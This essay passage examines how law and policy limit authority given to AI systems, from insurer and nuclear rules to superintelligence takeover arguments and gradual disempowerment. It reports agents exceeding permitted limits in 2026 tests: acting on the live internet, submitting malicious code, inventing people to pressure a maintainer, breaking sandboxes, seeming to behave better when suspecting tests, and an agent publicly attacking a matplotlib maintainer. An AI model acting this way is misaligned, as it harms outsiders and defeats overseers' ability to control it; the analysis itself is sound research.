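Several American states allow only clinicians to decide, on a health insurer's behalf, that care isn't medically necessary. California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make these decisions since January 2025. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and exercise independent judgement. Texas prohibits companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly".

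These laws restrict automated refusals but let insurers automate approvals. That is sensible where a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval.

Even when a law requires a clinician to make the decision, the clinician may simply sign off on the software's choice. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The Texas wording is harder to evade, but it doesn't make clear whether software that only flags a request as doubtful has "partly" made the refusal. There is no solid evidence yet on whether any of these laws has reduced wrongful refusals. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often appeals overturn refusals before and after each law, ideally also looking at similar states that didn't pass one.

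The state laws also don't cover traditional Medicare, which states can't regulate. The federal approval trial therefore operates in Texas and Arizona regardless of what those states require of private insurers.

For nuclear weapons, the limits are mostly political promises. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. A US defence law passed the next month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. Neither commitment lets any country inspect another's systems. No government is known to have handed over this decision, but the promises may not be the reason, since leaders have good reasons to keep it anyway.

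The Biden–Xi commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Suppose a warning system reports 200 incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. The president keeps full formal authority, but the right response depends almost entirely on whether the report is true. Britain, France and the United States made a broader commitment in 2022, to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing" such decisions as well as executing them. That wording covers AI that advises, though it doesn't specify what the people involved have to check.

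### Can a machine hold legal authority at all?

All these rules assume that a machine can make, or come close to making, a decision in the legal sense. The Federal Court of Australia cast doubt on this in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed A$1,156,788, of which about A$335,000 was interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. A tax officer typed some details into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter offered to accept A$839,115 and described this "payout figure" as including interest.

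Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later said that it had sent the letter by mistake and that he still owed most of the interest. All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, favoured Pintarich, but two ruled against him. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion as well as express it, and that the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

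The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown a decision because they hadn't meant it. Kerr also argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change because "technology has altered how decisions are in fact made". The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted that, given how many government departments already relied on automated systems.

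The majority's rule could protect the institution more than the public, even though it implies that software without a mind could never decide anything. The tax office used it to avoid being bound by a letter that favoured the taxpayer. An agency might also argue that an automated refusal isn't a decision, so there is nothing to review. But someone facing an automated debt could use the same rule to argue that nobody had validly decided they owed it. Both arguments remain open, because the majority accepted that its test may not suit every legal question.

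Parliament can avoid the problem by declaring that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Kerr cited an Australian law on business names that already does so. The disability insurance bill went much further. According to FeedBagel's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, it expressly allowed automation where a decision involves discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed". Those last words look like an answer to *Pintarich*. The bill also went well beyond the German rule, which allows full automation only where there is no discretion.

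Private companies have found it harder to avoid responsibility for their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Responsibility may be harder to assign when agents deal with other organisations' agents. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They propose a register that ties every agent to a legal person and checks each act against the agent's legal limits, but they list testing this in practice among the open questions.

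American law has long limited what Congress can delegate to government agencies. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can give an agency power only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses it. For questions of major importance, Congress must be especially explicit. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on these rules to suggest how people might delegate the governance of AI to AI systems. Agencies are a useful comparison because they often know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them, and may not share their goals.

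By this analogy, a grant of authority to an AI system should have a stated and limited purpose. People might keep some matters, such as military use of autonomous AI, for themselves or supervise them closely. Caputo also draws a lesson from how courts review experts. A judge may be unable to tell whether a pollution limit is correct, but can check that the agency considered the evidence, answered public comments and gave its true reasons, not ones it invented afterwards.

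The requirement to give true reasons may be the hardest to apply to AI. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings will eventually make its reasons easier to verify than an official's. Until then, a model's stated reasons, such as those ChatGPT gave for cancelling humanities grants, are weak evidence of its actual reasons. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and notes that administrative law doesn't fit AI in many places.

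The nondelegation doctrine is also a weak limit. The Supreme Court last struck down a federal law for breaching it in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a scheme in which a private company calculates the figures used to set a fee on telephone carriers, because the company only advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decision. Yet under the commission's rules, the fee takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. If courts treated software like that company, an agency could satisfy the doctrine by letting software propose decisions that become final unless an official objects.

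For someone who depends on a benefit, the constitutional right to due process probably offers more protection. Since 1970 the Supreme Court has required the government to offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments, whoever or whatever proposed the cut. In 2016 a federal court in Idaho ruled that a formula that set care budgets for disabled adults violated due process, because its results were arbitrary and people got too little information to challenge them. The court required the state to fix the formula and improve its appeals, and didn't need to settle whether the formula had been making decisions or giving advice.

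## Does limiting granted authority still work if AI becomes far more capable?

Laws on delegation bind the institutions that buy software, not the software itself. People who fear superintelligence expect the limits these laws set to work only until AI is capable enough to hack or persuade its way past them.

### Power without permission

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off, so a system that plans well will tend to seek these things whatever its goal. He lists skills that would let it get them without permission, including hacking, manipulating people, inventing technology and earning money. One skill might be enough to start with, because a system that can hack can steal money and pay people to do what it can't.

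If an AI system expects people to shut it down for misbehaving, it has a reason to behave well until they can no longer do so. Bostrom calls the switch to bad behaviour the "treacherous turn". If he is right, years of good behaviour under strict limits could mean only that the system was still too weak to break them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also argue that people shouldn't expect to foresee how a far more capable AI would get around their limits. Someone playing against the best chess program can predict that they will lose, but not which moves will beat them. By the same reasoning, an institution that blocks every route it can think of could still leave open routes that no person would think of. Allowing only the actions on a list avoids part of this problem, because it also blocks actions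 nobody thought to ban. But the AI may be first to find flaws in the software that enforces the list, and even an AI that is only permitted to give advice can influence whoever takes it.

The usual precedent is humans' dominance over other animals. Gorillas are much stronger than people and never granted them any authority, yet the survival of gorillas now depends on what people decide. Among humans, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. The Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the Incas, but they had steel and horses, and civil war and probably disease had weakened the empire. The conquest is good evidence that a small group can take power nobody meant to give it, but it does little to show that intelligence makes this possible. Pizarro also benefited from how much Inca authority rested with one man, whom he could take hostage.

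### Replies to the precedent

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) supports David Chapman's view that humans owe their power to culture more than to brains. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's accumulated discoveries and from institutions that let strangers cooperate.

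How much of that power Bob can use depends on his job, his money, his legal rights and whether anyone listens to him. Grace argues that the same would be true of an AI system, and that people could choose not to grant it much access. But she thinks AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating, which would help them use whatever access they get. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

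Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people will have AI too. A bank, for example, can use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own systems before an attacker exploits them. This reply is fairly convincing for hacking, as long as defenders get equally good tools in time and act on what they find. It is much weaker if one company has a far better model than everyone else, or if the defenders' AI is a copy of the system they are defending against.

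Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try a system in minor jobs before giving it important ones, so a system that takes instructions too literally would fail early. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an objection to this kind of trial. They call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals. The system Bostrom describes can't inspect its developers' minds, but it may not need to if they announce their tests.

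### One clever person or a hundred thousand copies

Grace's best argument against a sudden takeover is that large projects take many people. About 100,000 people worked for several years to build the first atomic bombs, so a single system somewhat smarter than a person could not come close to doing the same alone. She notes an exception for problems that depend on the best individual. If no mathematician can solve a problem, society can't either, so a system slightly better than the best mathematician surpasses everyone at once. In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, which arguably fits that exception.

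But a developer with enough computers can run 100,000 copies of an AI system. Grace acknowledges that the outcome depends on how much AI labour there is and how much of it serves the systems' own ends. In 2022 she could reasonably imagine the total staying small for decades, but that is harder to assume now.

The commenter who replied to Patel's May essay gave another reason to treat copies differently from people. Among humans, political skill and knowledge of what physics makes possible may belong to different people, such as a president and a physicist. Human groups have to bring such people together, and whoever does this gains power. Copies of one model could combine both kinds of understanding without having to win each other's trust.

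People also decide how many copies of an AI system run, since they own the computers and pay for the electricity. A cap on copies would therefore limit granted authority in a broad sense, though companies have strong commercial reasons to run more. Checking the copies' work is harder. If 100,000 copies each take one action a minute, they take 48 million in an eight-hour day. Reviewing them all would require 600,000 caseworkers, each checking eighty actions a day. In practice, other AI systems would do most of the reviewing, and if those are copies of the same system, they may share its errors and goals.

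### Authority taken in 2026

This dispute was mostly theoretical until recently. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (also in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

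In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to put pressure on its maintainer. Nobody had authorised the model to interact with the project. It could not approve the code itself, so it tried to deceive the maintainer, who could. The attempt failed because a human reviewer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but considered several cases to have come close.

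These actions also depended on access that people had left open. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but this also let the agents contact strangers. The testers had also chosen to switch off the developers' filters against misuse, and they hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible by permitted means, but agents also overstepped in some runs without the mistake.

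Anthropic has found four other incidents in which its models got into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that this access was accidental, whereas UK AISI had given it on purpose. The models had been told they had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates one incident to January 2026, but the company found it only in August because its first search had missed some records. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious, so such incidents seem to have been rare.

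Agents cooperated in a small way in the July test. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. The agents all had the same task, so this doesn't show that they shared a secret goal, but the testers hadn't planned for separate runs to help each other.

Better knowledge alone probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. It also often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The paper also found similar results in models from other companies.

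Anthropic (2026) cites a case from outside testing in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Like Mythos 5, it targeted the person who held the authority, using only its ability to publish.

### Are newer models more restrained?

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). On a different measure, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of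 simulated runs to about 30% for Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. So greater capability doesn't reliably make models more or less restrained.

Even a 3.1% violation rate would matter for a system that works all day. If each scenario carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one violation would reach 50% after 22 scenarios and 96% after 100. Ordinary work should be safer, because the researchers deliberately weakened the sandbox.

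A bigger uncertainty is why the newer Claude models improved. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Much of the improvement should carry over to real work if it came from training, but if it came from awareness of being tested, the models may behave worse wherever they believe nobody is checking, which would be a mild version of what Bostrom feared.

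There is no good evidence yet for the full version of Bostrom's argument. UK AISI believes the agents in the July incident were trying to finish the task they had been given. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four advanced models and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. The July incident does support an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, that a difficult task can itself give a system a reason to acquire access nobody offered. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) calls it essential that a test environment prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is good advice on either view of AI, and the authority view already relies on the same principle.

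### Patel's change of mind

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, after AI's rapid advance in mathematics, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

This forecast is consistent with Patel's May essay, which was about where power comes from. An AI that outdoes every mathematician still commands no army, and nobody regards it as a legitimate government. But Patel also argued for calm on the narrower ground that developers were training AI for economically valuable skills, such as coding, which have little to do with power. Patel acknowledged that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. If "every field" includes negotiation and political strategy, the forecast removes much of the reassurance from that training focus.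 An AI with those skills would still lack legitimacy, but it could work through somebody who has it.

The shorter timetable may also mean that limits aren't ready in time. Robodebt ran for four years after officials received their first warnings, and Europe's duties to oversee high-risk AI don't begin until December 2027. If Patel is right, institutions will soon have to supervise much more capable systems while they are still learning to supervise today's.

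### Authority that drifts away

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues take a third position in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI, without a superintelligence or a seizure of power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. A state that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey.

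As AI takes over that work, the incentive weakens. Companies that keep people in every decision lose business to companies that don't, and the winners can use their money to lobby against rules that would slow them down. This could happen even if every system follows its instructions perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and might even lead to extinction, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could lose their influence this way while still being alive and materially well off.

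This is close to the authority view, but it exposes a weakness in judging each delegation separately. Suppose an office could return to human caseworkers for $1 million in the first year, while its old staff are still around. Ten years later they have retired, and rebuilding the department would cost $40 million. Renewing the software is cheaper every year, but eventually the office can't afford to take the decisions back, even though it still has the formal right to do so.

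The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced and asked why the future wouldn't be fairly decentralised, with plenty of checks and balances and human owners. Company shareholders partly support his view, since they leave nearly every decision to managers and still get their dividends. But shareholders rely on courts, auditors and the threat of prison for managers. Owning AI would protect people in the same way only if they kept institutions that could enforce their ownership, and people who own no shares would need some other protection.

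Competition doesn't always reward the least careful company. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the market, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was heading for closure. They contrast this with social media, where social harms are hard to trace to one product and regulators have acted slowly. Gradual disempowerment would probably look more like social media, because there would be no single event, such as a crash, to investigate.

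The World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worrying that presidents and others in authority might come to rely on AI so much that they can't decide without it. In reply, Alex de Waal argues that society has already surrendered the choice to AI companies and their political allies, not to machines. His piece is a polemic and offers little measurement of how much authority has moved. But if he is right, rules that restrict only software would miss the people who benefit from it.

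In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over a five-year horizon, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Assuming modest precautions, the experts still put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% for dangerous capabilities and for the centralisation of power, but no longer for competitive dynamics. Their definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The percentages are also opinions, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates like these are too poorly grounded to guide policy.

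### Should a better system get more authority?

Limiting granted authority still works up to a point, since a more reliable agent should pass Heiner's test for more kinds of action. But a good record is evidence of only some kinds of trustworthiness.

Suppose an office thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is reliable, a 49% chance that it is careless, and a 1% chance that it will behave well until the stakes are high and then cheat. If the system makes thousands of small decisions without a mistake, the office can practically rule out carelessness. The chance that the system is reliable rises to about 98%, but the chance that it will cheat when the stakes are high also rises, to about 2%, because a system that cheats only then would have the same perfect record. The office has good reason to trust the system with more small decisions, but the record doesn't help it tell whether the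 system is reliable or waiting to cheat.

Greater trust can also raise the total risk. Anthropic described an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, but also as probably posing the greatest alignment-related risk. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the company's documentation, explains that a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions it misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often but does twenty times the damage each time, expected harm doubles.

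Anthropic made its most worrying observations of Mythos Preview only after staff had begun using it internally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore argues for releasing systems in stages, monitoring them in use, renewing their authorisation repeatedly and relying less on pre-release tests. A system that performed well would get temporary authority, and someone would have to decide each time whether to renew it.

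Making AI more competent doesn't determine who should be accountable for its decisions. Accurate software can still wrongly cut off a claimant's benefit, and someone then has to explain the decision, pay for the damage and change the rule. Software can't pay compensation or lose its career over a mistake. Some decisions also depend on values, such as how much needless jail time is acceptable in a bail system, and better predictions can't supply those values. The people who live under such decisions have a claim to choose and remove whoever makes them.

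Accountable officials performed terribly in Robodebt and the Post Office scandal, and many faced few consequences. That is a reason to enforce accountability better, since replacing them with software would leave nobody to hold responsible. Accountability doesn't require a person to approve every decision. An airline answers for a crash whether or not the autopilot was flying. Similarly, a legislature could let very accurate software decide claims and still make a named agency liable for the software's errors.

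The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged that developers, governments and regulators are most responsible for addressing AI risks, but that users and the general public are most vulnerable to them.

### Limits that help on both views

A policymaker who can't tell which view is right can start with measures that help either way.

| Measure | If the danger is a fallible system with too much authority | If the danger is a capable system that takes power |
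|---|---|---|
| Access only to what the task needs | Limits the damage from mistakes | Closes easy routes, though the system may find others |
| Live monitoring and incident reports | Finds faults sooner | May catch a bad attempt early, unless the system hides it |
| Trained staff and a working alternative | Keeps services running when software fails | Makes it affordable to switch the system off |
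| Independent appeals for the people affected | Correct individual decisions | Do very little |
| Research on alignment and models' internals | Useful, but a better rule or reviewer may help more | Essential |
| Freely downloadable models | Spread power and help defenders | Put dangerous systems beyond recall |
| Licences or a ban on building the most capable AI | May concentrate power in a few companies | Among the most important measures |

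The measures in the first three rows, especially the third, would also slow the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Narayanan and Kapoor would add protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, which they expect to help however AI develops.

The two views lead to different spending priorities. A government with $100 million could pay for tribunals that correct wrongful refusals this year, or for research into whether a future model is deceiving its developers. The tribunals' benefits are much easier to measure. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the tribunals would do nothing to prevent human extinction, and even the research would probably come too late. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because they think no limit on its use would hold.

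The recommendations in the last two rows are opposites, and compromise may not help. Narayanan and Kapoor want many developers and several regulators, partly because reliance on a few models creates single points of failure. They also warn that some safety measures would increase the power people fear, by giving AI systems more private data and more autonomy so they can make safety decisions themselves. Someone who expects superintelligence would answer that each additional developer makes it more likely that one of them will lose control.

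The historical evidence on unchecked rulers is also relevant to an international body able to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere. Such a body would need inspectors, access to data centres and some means of enforcement. Its staff would be ordinary people with a great deal of authority, so it would need courts that could overrule it and governments that could replace its leaders. Those checks would make it safer, but they would also give a country or company that wanted to continue a dangerous project more ways to delay being stopped.
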